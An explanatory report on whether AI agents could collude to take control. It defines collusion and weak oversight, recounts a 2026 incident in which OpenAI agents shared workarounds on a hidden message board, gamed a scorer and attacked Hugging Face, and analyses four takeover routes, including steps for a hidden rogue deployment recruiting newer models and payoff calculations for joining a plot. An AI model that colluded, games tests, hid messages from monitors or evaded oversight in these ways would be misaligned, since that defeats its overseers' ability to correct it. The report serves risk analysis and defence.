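# Could AI agents collude to take control? Likelihood, required capabilities and advance warning when oversight is weak

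## What is collusion among AI agents, and when is oversight weak?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a computer or the web. Companies now run thousands of agents to write software, answer customers and do research, and people read only part of what the agents produce. Some researchers worry that so many agents could cooperate against the people in charge of them and, in the worst case, permanently take control from humans. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which the company had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

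This report covers how likely AI agents are to collude to take control, what abilities they would need to succeed, and whether smaller failures would come first, early and clearly enough for people to act on them. The answers depend on how a few terms are defined, and writers use some of these terms, especially "collusion", in different senses.

### Agents, instances and links

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, describe an agent as a system in which a model works in a loop, planning a step, acting through a tool, observing the result and starting again. Software called a harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. It can also halt the loop at set points until a person approves the next step. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense.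 When Reid and colleagues write that agents "plan" or "collude", they mean a pattern of behaviour and its effects, and do not imply human-like understanding or intent.

An instance is one running copy of a model. Each instance has its own context, meaning the text it has received and produced so far, and two instances of the same model can work on unrelated jobs without access to each other's work. Training a leading model is expensive but copying it is cheap, so a developer can spread the cost of training over millions of instances, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Running many instances also saves time, and coding products already start several worker agents to handle parts of one job in parallel. Testing can require even more instances. According to METR, the experiments that OpenAI began on 8 July 2026 launched tens of thousands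 of agents. The test had 898 tasks, and repeated attempts by several models quickly add up to that many.

A hypothetical firm has 500 purchasing agents, all instances of one model, each buying for a different department. Whether these agents form a group depends on the links between them. A link is any channel through which one agent affects another, even if it carries no messages. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, counts agents as interacting when they change a shared environment. If the firm switched off all messaging between its agents, the order database would still link them, because a note in the comments field of an order reaches every agent that opens it.

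### Teamwork, miscoordination and conflict

Much of the cooperation among linked agents is what their owners want. Sixty of the firm's agents might pool their paper orders to get a bulk discount, using a channel the firm built for that purpose. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that communication between agents "is not problematic behavior on its own", since the company trains and deploys systems whose agents confer on a common task. Traffic between agents is therefore poor evidence of collusion. An investigator has to ask whether the people responsible allowed the cooperation and whom it harms.

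Hammond and colleagues classify failures in groups of agents by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' goals agree. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. At the firm, two agents share the job of keeping the warehouse stocked, but each leaves ordering gloves to the other, so no gloves arrive. Better models do not always prevent this. In one experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

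Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome that the parties could have made better for at least one of them without making it worse for another. Suppose two departments' agents bid against each other for the last pallet of a scarce part, and the winner pays more than the list price. If the loser had let the winner buy the pallet at list price, the winner's department would have saved money and the loser's would have been no worse off.

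Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another. But conflict and collusion stem from the agents' goals, so greater ability may make the results worse. Poor coordination among today's agents is therefore weak evidence that later ones will be harmless.

### Collusion

The firm requires a manager's approval for any order above 10,000 euros. Approval takes days, and the agents' instructions stress speed. Some of the agents begin to collude, though none seeks power or money for itself. They divide large orders among themselves so that each part falls below the limit, and they confirm one another's deliveries without checking them.

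Economists and lawyers generally use "collusion" to mean secretive cooperation between parties at someone else's expense, as when rival companies fix prices. Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion more loosely, as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Under their definition, the agents need not be rivals, and even agents with identical goals can collude if their developers or users did not intend that goal (a condition known as misalignment). *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published by collusion.wiki in September 2026, applies the term to agents that help one another do better at their task by means their developers never meant them to use.

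A stricter definition of collusion suits the question of takeover better. Under this definition, agents collude when they cooperate in a way that the people responsible for them did not approve and that works against those people or others. Sharing answers to a test still counts, because it spoils the test for whoever runs it. Two agents that swap a harmless tip through an unapproved file are not colluding, although they have broken a rule about communication.

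Collusion also varies in how much of it an observer could see. Agents may discuss a plan openly, hide messages inside innocent-looking text (steganography), or settle on a common strategy without exchanging messages, by watching what the others do (tacit collusion, in economics). German petrol stations seem to offer a real case of tacit collusion. After many of them adopted pricing software from 2017 on, margins rose by 28% in places with two competing stations, according to a 2020 study by Assad and colleagues that Hammond and colleagues cite. Reid and colleagues, who use the version published in 2024, give roughly 36% for places with two or three. The programs were far simpler than today's language models and had no channel for communicating with one another.

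### Correlated failure

One of the firm's suppliers starts writing prices with a comma as the decimal mark. The same morning, all 500 agents read 12,50 as 1,250 and overpay a hundredfold. Each agent would have made the mistake alone, though an accountant who saw only the payments might suspect collusion. This is a correlated failure, in which many agents fail in the same way at once because they share a model or an environment, whether or not they communicate. Reid and colleagues remark that a flaw in one specification recurs identically in every instance, which has no equivalent in a workforce of independently minded employees.

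Buying models from several developers helps less than one might hope. Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

The obvious way to tell correlated failure from collusion is to run each agent alone, without letting it see what the others do. Any behaviour that depends on interaction between the agents should then stop, but such behaviour may still be innocent. In AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat, OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts in mid-2025. Another company's model, Claude Sonnet, looked for the list and created an empty file with a fitting name. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real, and four agents searched for four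 days while people told them that it did not exist. The error could not have spread without interaction between the agents, but they were not working against anyone.

The two problems need different remedies. Cutting the links between the purchasing agents would stop the order-splitting but would not correct the misread prices. Both problems, however, weaken a popular safeguard, which is to have one AI model check another. The checker may miss errors because it is built on the same model, or let them through because it is colluding. Hammond and colleagues warn that several leading proposals for keeping AI safe rely on models not colluding.

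### What counts as a takeover

In a takeover, AI systems gain control of humanity's future and people cannot take it back. The order-splitting falls far short of that, because it ends as soon as somebody revokes the agents' access to the firm's accounts. An accident can do more damage than a small conspiracy, but it is not a takeover, because no agent is trying to stop people from repairing the damage. A crime committed with AI is also different, because a person is in control. For example, a manager who orders the agents to pay invoices from a sham company can be identified and arrested.

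Agents can also escape control on a smaller scale. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. An example would be twenty purchasing agents that rented a server with their firm's money and kept running there after the firm had closed their project. Reid and colleagues use "rogue replication" for a further step, in which an agent copies itself, secures computing power and evades shutdown, creating a self-sustaining population without any organisation's consent. Even then, people keep their courts, power stations and armies, and can try to hunt the agents down. It becomes a takeover only if such efforts would fail. That threshold is hard to identify in advance, because people learn whether they can reverse a loss of control mainly by trying.

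### When oversight is weak

Oversight is weak when agents' actions and messages go mostly unwatched, or when people review them too late to stop harm. An outsider with access to a deployment could judge how weak its oversight is by checking four things.

Oversight depends partly on whether anybody watches the messages between agents. A firm may log its chat channel but overlook the comments field. Reid and colleagues advise monitoring every kind of output, including hidden data in files and the timing of actions. Even a complete log helps only if the reader understands it. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which Motwani and colleagues told models to pass secret messages while an equally capable overseer watched. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and the older GPT-3.5 18%. Current models are far more capable than either. Developers can also weaken oversight by training agents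 to look clean to the monitor, which rewards concealment. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend keeping monitors' scores out of training.

Whether people can review actions in time depends partly on how many there are. If each of the 500 agents places 40 orders a day, the firm has 20,000 to review. Two employees who spend a minute on each order for eight hours get through 960, less than 5%. Tired reviewers also tend to approve actions without checking them properly. Reid and colleagues suggest testing for this by planting known bad cases among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. Oversight also depends on what happens to an action while people are deciding. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At the invented firm, every order goes through unless somebody objects, so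 a reviewer who is too slow can't stop it.

Oversight is also weak when monitors exist but aren't running. Before July 2026 OpenAI had built programs that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company had also deliberately disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. The company estimates that its monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is for the late August version of the system, after OpenAI had studied the incident for weeks, and the July version might have done worse.

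The last check is whether an agent can report others. Suppose one purchasing agent receives a proposal to split an order and declines. If it only has tools for placing orders, its refusal doesn't stop the other agents. If it can also contact a human auditor, it could expose the whole scheme, but this helps only if the auditor reads the report and has the authority to stop the agents. Human failures can block a warning as easily as software failures can. A team at OpenAI noticed agents using a message board in late May 2026, yet the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realize that the board existed.

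All four checks depend on one organisation being able to see every agent. Once the suppliers use agents too, each company holds only its own logs, so there can be almost no oversight of how agents from two firms interact, even if each firm oversees its own agents well.

### Warning shots

A warning shot is a visible failure, short of catastrophe, that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act. The missing gloves alone are not a warning shot because they don't reveal a larger danger. If an auditor discovers that 30 agents have been splitting orders and vouching for one another's deliveries, the firm learns that its agents will work together to get around a limit, and it can ask what they might do with access to its payroll or servers. The failure counts as a warning shot even if the firm ignores it.

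OpenAI applied the term to the July incident, calling it a warning "for us and for the world". One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agreed that it was a major one and said it "might be the last one we get". That fear is consistent with the definition, because agents that got better at hiding their cooperation would leave people fewer visible failures to learn from.

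## By what routes could colluding agents take control?

How much warning people would get depends partly on how a takeover would unfold. Researchers have described four main threat models, or step-by-step accounts of how the harm could happen. In one, agents hide their aims until they can all defect at once. In another, a swarm (a large group of agents that share information and divide up work) forms around a shared obstacle and turns against its operators without having planned to. In a third, a secret group of agents inside an AI company recruits each newer model until the group controls the company's work. In the fourth, people place AI systems throughout firms, governments and armies, and find out too late that the systems act together.

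### Schemers that wait for the right moment

A model is scheming when it hides misaligned aims from people while it waits for a chance to act on them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this danger the "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Because of it, testing a system in a closed environment before release may not reveal harmful aims. John Danaher explains in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (3)* (2014) that a system with harmful aims has the same reason to behave well in the test as a system with good ones, because good behaviour gets it released. It would reveal its aims only once people were too weak to stop it.

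Bostrom had in mind a single AI far ahead of any rival, which would need no accomplices. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a version with many systems. Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* argues that training could produce systems that seek influence, because such systems would perform well to win trust and wider use. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) explains why they might all act at once.

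For a joint defection to happen, many AI systems must acquire aims that a loss of human control would serve. Each must understand its situation well enough to see that rebelling alone would fail, and training and testing must fail to catch the problem. AI systems must also do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, so that the defectors include the monitors. Finally, there must be a time when a joint attempt could succeed and each system expects enough others to take part.

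Christiano compares that moment to a coup. Suppose that 100 AI systems run a country's infrastructure and that a takeover succeeds only if at least 60 join. A system that expects 10 others to join does best to behave, since the rest would stop it, but one that expects 80 has no such reason to hold back. Either expectation comes true if all the systems share it. A war could move them from the first expectation to the second by making it harder for people to respond. If 20 systems were then enough, a small group could lead the rest to join by defecting openly. The systems might tell one another when to act, but they might not need to if they could all see the war.

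Several things could prevent this. Developers adjust a model's behaviour gradually, so training may instil roughly the intended aims before the model can scheme, which Christiano finds reassuring. Some systems may also lack patience. If a system wanted only to control one computer for 30 seconds, it would act early and people would see the failure. A schemer also can't easily find out whether others are schemers, because a loyal system could report the question. Even two schemers may want incompatible things.

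The idea of a treacherous turn is hard to test. Danaher points out that if a schemer would behave well, no amount of good behaviour can rule out such a turn, and a dangerous AI might already exist and be hiding its abilities. Danaher suspects Bostrom would accept that a long record of good behaviour lowers the odds, but finds no such qualification in Bostrom's chapter. Christiano was more hopeful, and in 2023 expected that laboratory experiments would probably reveal the problem in advance if it was real.

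### A swarm that turns without a plan

Agents could also turn on people without having hidden any aim beforehand. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns of "sudden turns" by large groups of agents whose misalignment is context-dependent, meaning it appears only in some situations. For example, a model might behave well in nearly every setting but cheat when given a task it cannot do.

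One route starts when many agents meet the same obstacle. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were working on a test whose creators estimated that roughly 30 to 40% of its tasks were impossible. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who co-wrote the outside investigation of the agents' attack on Hugging Face, gives that figure in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*. The agents then need a channel for sharing workarounds, and each has to treat its peers' cheating as a reason to join in, as some of OpenAI's agents did. Up to this point, the swarm is only working against a test. To threaten its operators, it must come to treat people as the obstacle and act against them before they can shut it down, for example by disabling their monitoring.

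A correlated failure could also make many agents misbehave at once. In Anderson's example, an AI company's agents all work on a shared codebase. A planted trigger or an odd passage of text in that code could set off the same misbehaviour in every agent that reads it. Anderson suggests that, in the extreme case, all of these agents might suddenly attempt a takeover.

The step from cheating on a test to opposing people is the most doubtful. Cotra says the July agents barely thought about people. They were trying to fool an automated scorer because they had read a paper that described one. Cotra thinks they would probably have tried as hard to fool human reviewers if the paper had described those instead. They might have read staff messages to see whether anyone had noticed, and kept quieter if so. Cotra doubts that this would have been harder than what they did. The investigators could not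 check by rerunning the episode, because OpenAI had withdrawn the main model.

Such a swarm is also fragile. The agents lose their reason to band together if the developer fixes the impossible tasks. Each July agent had a limited budget and stopped when it submitted its answer, whereas permanent control requires an aim that outlasts any single run. Researchers disagree about whether a swarm's aims would grow that far. Anderson notes that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the episode is weak evidence that a swarm can corrupt well-behaved agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues, whom Anderson cites, studied how misaligned ideas spread between agents and found the risk easy to reduce for now. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport attributes much of the excitement about the July swarm to commentators primed by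 stories of escaping superintelligence.

Anderson accepts that failures of this kind are less dangerous than coordinated scheming. But they weaken the common argument that a model is safe if it has no hidden aim that it pursues everywhere. A developer may show this and still not know what a thousand copies of the model will do when they all get stuck.

### A rogue deployment that recruits newer models

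In August 2026, Cotra described how a swarm that began inside an AI company could gain lasting power, starting with a rogue deployment.

1. Agents with hard tasks and limited budgets look for more resources. Some of them obtain the permissions of an ordinary employee and start new agents that no person launched, with monitoring switched off.
2. The hidden group, perhaps 100 to 10,000 agents, runs on a share of the company's computing power too small to attract attention.
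3. The company produces a new model every few weeks. The group sends the model instructions on how to join, or tampers with its training data to make it loyal.
4. Staff hand over more and more research to AI systems, so more of the company's work passes through the group, which also interferes with the tools that staff would use to discover it.
5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on the company's models, and the group can use that dependence to seize physical power.

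Cotra considers AI companies the best place in the world for an AI system to gain power, because the newest models and huge amounts of computing power are already there. A hidden group would also be hard to notice amid all the work people willingly hand to agents. The METR investigators relied heavily on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the July transcripts, and Cotra says they had no protection against that model lying to them. Agents make so many ordinary mistakes that a deliberate omission might look like another mistake.

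There is some evidence on the early steps. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* reports METR's 2026 conclusion that models had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments". But Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* quotes METR's judgement that agents of February and March 2026 could not have hidden a sizeable one from an active investigation by the company. Models have improved since then. In August, Cotra thought that a lasting, covert deployment would quite likely become possible within six months, if it was not already, unless companies improved their security dramatically.

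The July events also provide a small precedent for passing work on to a newer group. According to Cotra, agents in a later test, which used a different model, found the earlier message board and built on its contents. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* adds that later agents found keys the swarm had left behind and used them to gain administrator access to an OpenAI computing cluster. Their activity was so conspicuous that it set off the company's alarm on 19 July. A group trying to survive for months would have to be far more careful.

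Recruitment may be the hardest part to sustain, because every new model that hears about the group could report it. If each new model had a 10% chance of exposing the group, the group would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten models and a 12% chance of surviving twenty. These odds assume that the models decide independently. If the models come from similar training, the group's chances may be much better, since a successor to a model that joined may well join too. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes tests in a fictional AI company in which some models secretly altered the work. Several others made unauthorised changes but disclosed them, and a recruit that disclosed its changes could expose the whole group.

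A company could also compare the jobs running on its chips with the jobs its staff approved. This would find hidden agents even if they behaved well, unless they had falsified the records. More time may help too, because people will have fewer chances to notice something wrong if AI research speeds up sharply. But Cotra is not convinced that they would catch the group even if the process took twice as long.

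### Systems that people cannot do without

Agents that controlled an AI company's models would not yet control a country. The last step in Cotra's sequence relies on society's dependence on AI systems, which could also lead to takeover without any secret group at an AI company. Christiano's 2023 talk assumes a world in which AI systems run factories, data centres and investment firms, write most code, handle litigation and would fight any war. In that world, companies and states adopt AI systems mainly because they work well. Because few people still understand the most important fields, AI systems also take over monitoring one another.

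In *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes two ways people could lose control of automated systems. In the violent version, a war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes some systems to fail. These failures worsen the disturbance and cause more systems to fail, until people cannot recover. The bloodless version has no obvious catastrophe. Military leaders issue an order and find that nobody carries it out, and their attempts to respond depend on the same systems.

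TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous abilities in AI models, describes a similar scenario, *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding*, in which AI systems in different roles work together to take over. Its founders announced the site in January 2026 in PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory's *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*. They write that they cannot predict how a takeover would unfold, and claim only that such scenarios become possible once AI systems have the necessary abilities.

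The scenario page cites four works, and each supports a different part of the story. A McKinsey report deals with people, agents and robots sharing work. A report by Hammond and colleagues covers the risks of collusion, and Motwani and colleagues tested secret messages between models. Holden Karnofsky argues in his 2022 essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* that human-level AI systems could win a conflict with all of humanity, largely because people could run hundreds of millions of copies. He sets aside whether or why the systems would attack. None of the four works shows that systems in separate institutions would choose the same moment and the same side.

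This route looks weakest there, because an army's AI system and its enemy's have opposed tasks, and a bank's system may come from a different developer than the one auditing it. Christiano answers that the danger applies to systems that developers produce in a similar way, which may share a flaw whatever their jobs are. Institutions can reduce the danger by using unrelated models to check one another and by keeping people able to run essential services by hand. Both cost money, and a country that fears falling behind its rivals may not want to pay.

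Dependence on AI is still growing. In 2023, Christiano thought people would probably be fine if every system trained with deep learning turned against them at once. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) urges government agencies and contractors to treat AI models as possible insider threats, like employees who might betray their employer. Some of these models have access to classified information and secure military networks. This access falls well short of control over an army, but people can see it spreading and could decide to limit it without first catching an agent misbehaving.

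### How the four routes compare

Nobody has measured most of the properties in the table, so the entries are judgements based on each account and on the July events.

| Route | Number of agents | Need for communication | Need for long-term aims | Speed | Dependence on weak oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting schemers | One, if it is far ahead of all rivals; otherwise many | Low, if a public event can serve as the signal | High, and the aims must hold across situations | Long wait, then a fast strike | High in training and testing, where the aims must escape notice |
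| Sudden swarm | Hundreds or more | High, unless a shared environment affects all agents alike | Low at the start | Hours to days | Very high, because an early alert could end it |
| Rogue deployment | Perhaps 100 to 10,000 at first | High, to recruit each new model | High once the group outlives its first task | Months or longer | Very high throughout |
| Entrenched systems | Very many, across institutions | Moderate, and lower if the systems share flaws | High for a planned takeover, low for a cascade of failures | Years of growing dependence, then a sudden or barely visible loss of control | High, because AI systems do most of the overseeing |

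The routes can also combine. Cotra's hidden group begins as a swarm given impossible tasks, and might later behave like a schemer while it waits for governments to depend on it. A safeguard against one route can be useless against another. For example, blocking messages between agents would hinder a swarm, but not schemers that take the outbreak of a war as their signal to act.

### One agent or many?

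After the July attack, some researchers complained that safety work focused too much on single agents. They argued that OpenAI had failed to watch for group dangers that others had already described, and that commentators then treated the attack mainly as a sign of what one misaligned model might do. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report, likewise warns that testing models individually may miss risks that arise when they interact.

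Anderson supports the complaint mainly by arguing that a group may lack the safety properties of its members. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, whom Anderson cites, show that a group of agents can fail to accept correction even when each member accepts it. In 2025 a hacking group split a spying campaign into harmless-looking pieces and gave them to separate Claude agents, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch that the pieces were harmful together. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, which holds that general intelligence may first appear in groups of specialised agents that each lack it. If so, a developer could test every agent separately and find nothing alarming.

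Defenders of the single-agent view can reply that 1,200 instances of the same model with similar instructions are hardly 1,200 independent parties. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, said that "it's like one guy, really". On this view, it makes sense to fix the model, because a swarm could not have formed if no instance had been willing to cheat. Christiano's essay partly supports this reply, because it treats influence-seeking as the same basic danger whether the reasoning happens in one computer or across an economy of agents. Even Anderson allows that one could regard a whole swarm as a single agent that is less aligned than its members.

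Groups of agents are not always more capable than single agents. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, 2026) cites evidence that a single agent with the same budget for thinking can match or beat a group at questions that take several steps of reasoning. According to Anderson, Anthropic found that a swarm detected about as many software flaws as separate agents did for the same amount of text processed. But Anderson argues that numbers help more in a real attack, because many agents can act before the defenders respond.

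The single-agent view works best for identical schemers, which may reach the same decision without any contact. It fits the July swarm less well because its members did not all behave alike. One agent devised a scheme to probe the scorer and persuaded others to take part, then backed out when its turn came to run a riskier test. Others gave up their remaining chances under pressure from their peers. Testing one instance could show a developer that the model is willing to cheat, but not how it would behave when exchanging messages with other agents.

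## Would agents have reason to side with one another against people?

Any takeover that needs many agents requires each of them to prefer joining over staying out or telling a person. Researchers have argued for more than a decade about whether advanced AI systems would have that preference. The answer also affects how far people can rely on one AI system to check another.

### Yudkowsky's argument and Drexler's reply

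Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks sufficiently capable systems would cooperate with one another. In *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015), Christiano quotes Yudkowsky's advice that people who can't reach a goal safely with one AI shouldn't imagine doing it safely with two or more. In a 2022 exchange with the engineer Eric Drexler, Yudkowsky considered a case where people build 20 systems far more intelligent than themselves and try to give each one a motive to betray the rest. He argued that if all 20 would do better by cooperating, they would have a reason to look for a way around the arrangement, and would be better at finding one than the people who designed it.

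Yudkowsky also suggested that each system could estimate how the others were likely to think, then cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return. People could not join such a pact because they can't predict the systems' thinking well enough. If they could, Yudkowsky added, they could strike a bargain with one system and wouldn't need 20.

Simple programs can already cooperate on such terms. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes programs that play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each program can read the other's source code, and one called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because of a result in logic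 called Löb's theorem. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then the system can prove the statement. Here the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". If it were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By Löb's theorem, a proof therefore exists, and both cooperate. FairBot does not need to check that its opponent is a copy, and no opponent can exploit it.

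Today's agents are a long way from being able to prove to one another how they will act. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can prove from them what it will do. Tools for reading a model's intentions may help overseers before they help colluding agents, because a company has better access to its own models than another firm's agents have.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) called collusion "fragile and easily disrupted". He argues that it becomes harder as systems become more varied and take on opposed roles, and that larger numbers can also make it harder. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) restates the argument, contrasting six conditions that help collusion with six that disrupt it, and gives ordinary design choices that would produce the disruptive ones.

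| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Design choice that disrupts it |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors | Ask several different systems for competing proposals |
| The plot can succeed even if some refuse | The plot fails unless everyone joins | Add varied critics, any one of which might expose it |
| Similar actors, for example with shared histories and aims | Varied actors, for example with different histories or opposed aims | Give proposers and critics opposed tasks |
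| Any actor can communicate with any other | Information flows through a few limited channels | Connect components only where the work requires it |
| Repeated decisions, with actions that others can observe | One-off decisions that others can barely observe | Use fixed models that keep no memory from one problem to the next |
| All the actors know that these conditions hold | Actors lack knowledge about their strategic situation | Train each system on the information its own task needs |

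Drexler claims only that some arrangements of very capable systems would resist collusion, so an example of a group that would collude does not refute him. Yudkowsky granted that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but he doubted that they could protect the world from the stronger ones that somebody would build a few months later. Drexler thought they could, by designing and testing defences while people still had the advantage. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how useful AI systems become before they can collude reliably.

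Drexler's conditions were meant for systems that answer questions. Agents that work for days, remember what they have done and share a workspace meet several of the conditions in the left-hand column. Drexler also expected variety to come naturally, because it improves the quality of answers. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, point out that agents that deal with one another already often run on the same family of models, partly because users pick from the few most capable ones. A company that wants variety may have to use a weaker model somewhere, and it would have to guess how much this improved safety. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this area, still lists work it would like to support that includes general results on how similarity, number and communication affect collusion.

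### Do different aims make AI systems enemies?

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues against the hope that people could play AI systems off against one another. The reasoning behind that hope is that if several systems end up with aims nobody intended, those aims will probably differ, and each system might prefer a deal with people to a rival's victory.

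During the 2022 exchange, one of Yudkowsky's critics argued that two systems that want to remake the universe in different ways are in a constant-sum game, where one system's gain is always the other's loss. The critic said any alliance between them will last only until one can overpower the other. Another participant replied that this leaves out the case in which people switch both systems off, and Yudkowsky endorsed the reply.

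| Outcome | First system | Second system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system takes control | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second system takes control | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| People switch both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two systems' payoffs add up to 1 if one of them takes control and 0 if people stop both, so the game is not constant-sum, and no rescaling can make it so. If the systems defeat people together and then toss a coin for control, each can expect 0.5 on average. In a constant-sum version, victory might be worth 1, defeat −1, and a shutdown of both systems 0. The coin toss would then be worth 0 on average, the same as a shutdown, and neither system would have a reason to make the deal.

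Yudkowsky's side is right about the mathematics. The critic accepted the point for this table, but preferred to count people as a third player who could also win. With exactly one winner, the three payoffs always add up to 1. But a constant-sum game with three players still leaves plenty of room for alliances. If three children are sharing a cake, for example, any two can agree to split it and leave the third with none.

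The cake example doesn't determine which two will side together, and the critic made a good point that people could ally with one AI system against another. Suppose that two systems acting together would defeat people 40% of the time and then toss a coin for control, giving each a 20% chance of getting it. If people offered the first system something it valued as much as a 30% chance of control in return for exposing the second, it would do better to accept. For this to work, the system must believe that people will keep their promise once the danger has passed, and people must be able to tell a true accusation from a false one.

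Two systems with exactly opposed aims would have no motive to ally with each other. Yudkowsky accepts this, but thinks that building such a pair would take far more control over a model's aims than current training methods give. Rewarding two models for beating each other at a task does not ensure that their aims will be opposed in general.

### When does joining pay?

Suppose a successful plot is worth V to an agent, getting caught is worth −C, and staying out is worth 0. If the plot succeeds with probability p, joining has an expected value of pV − (1 − p)C, which is positive when p is greater than C/(V + C). With V = 9 and C = 1, the agent joins if it thinks the plot has more than a 10% chance of success. If V = 1 and C = 9, the threshold rises to 90%.

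Nobody knows what V and C would be for a real agent, but we can say what would raise or lower them. An agent that cares only about finishing today's task gains almost nothing from a takeover, so its V is close to zero and it has no reason to take the risk. A model whose developer plans to replace it next month has little to lose, which lowers C. Distrust of its allies lowers an agent's V. If it expects them to cheat it out of more than half its gains, so that V falls from 9 to 4, it needs a 20% chance of success instead of 10%.

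People can also reward agents for staying loyal. If the reward is worth S to an agent, the agent joins only when p exceeds (C + S)/(V + C). In the example with V = 9 and C = 1, a reward of 2 raises the threshold from 10% to 30%. This is the same bargain offered to the first system above, and it depends just as much on whether the agent believes the offer.

The calculation changes again if agents that stay out also share the gains from a successful plot. Suppose a plot has a 50% chance of success with 1,199 agents and a 50.1% chance if one more joins. That last agent can expect 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 if it stays out and 0.501 × 9 − 0.499 × 1, or about 4.0, if it joins. It does better by staying out, but if every agent reasons this way, no plot starts. Human rebellions face the same free-rider problem. Identical agents might avoid it, because an agent that expects all the others to choose as it does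 is comparing 4.0 if all join with zero if none do.

### Why similarity matters more than number

A plot also has to stay secret until it succeeds. Suppose 1,200 agents, about as many as used the message board in July 2026, are plotting, and a single report to a person would end the plot. If each agent independently has a 0.1% chance of reporting, the chance that none does is 0.999 to the power of 1,200, or about 30%. If each has a 1% chance, the plot stays secret only about six times in a million. But if all 1,200 are copies that always make the same decision, a 1% chance that they report leaves a 99% chance that the plot stays secret.

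The chance of secrecy therefore depends on the number of separate decisions. The table shows this chance when the agents fall into groups whose members all decide alike.

| Separate decisions among 1,200 agents | Each has a 0.1% chance of reporting | Each has a 1% chance of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99% |
| 10 | 99% | 90% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% |
| 1,200 | 30% | 0.0006% |

Doubling the number of identical copies does not change the top row. Splitting the same 1,200 agents into 100 independent groups cuts the chance of secrecy from 99% to 37% when each group has a 1% chance of reporting. Large numbers of agents therefore make secrecy harder only if the agents vary, although Drexler lists large numbers and variety as separate obstacles to collusion.

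The risk of exposure also affects whether an agent joins. Suppose the plot is certain to succeed if nobody reports it. An agent with V = 9 and C = 1 then joins only if the chance that nobody reports it is above 10%. With 1,200 independent agents, that requires each one's chance of reporting to be below about 0.19%, or one in 520. If each agent's chance is 1%, joining stops being worthwhile once the plot has more than 229 members. Small increases in willingness to report could therefore deter a large and varied group from starting a plot, provided that its members know about the increases and that people act on reports.

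These figures depend on what "deciding alike" means. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two instances of one model that read the same text can have the same probability of reporting but make different choices. If each of 1,200 copies independently has a 1% chance of reporting, about 12 will report, and the plot will fail as surely as it would among unrelated agents. The 99% figure applies when the uncertainty is about the model itself, for example when there is a 99% chance that its training left it never willing to report in that situation and a 1% chance that it always would. Copies are dangerous in this way if their shared probability of reporting is very close to zero. A developer can measure that probability by placing one model in the same situation thousands of times, although a model that recognised the test might behave better than usual.

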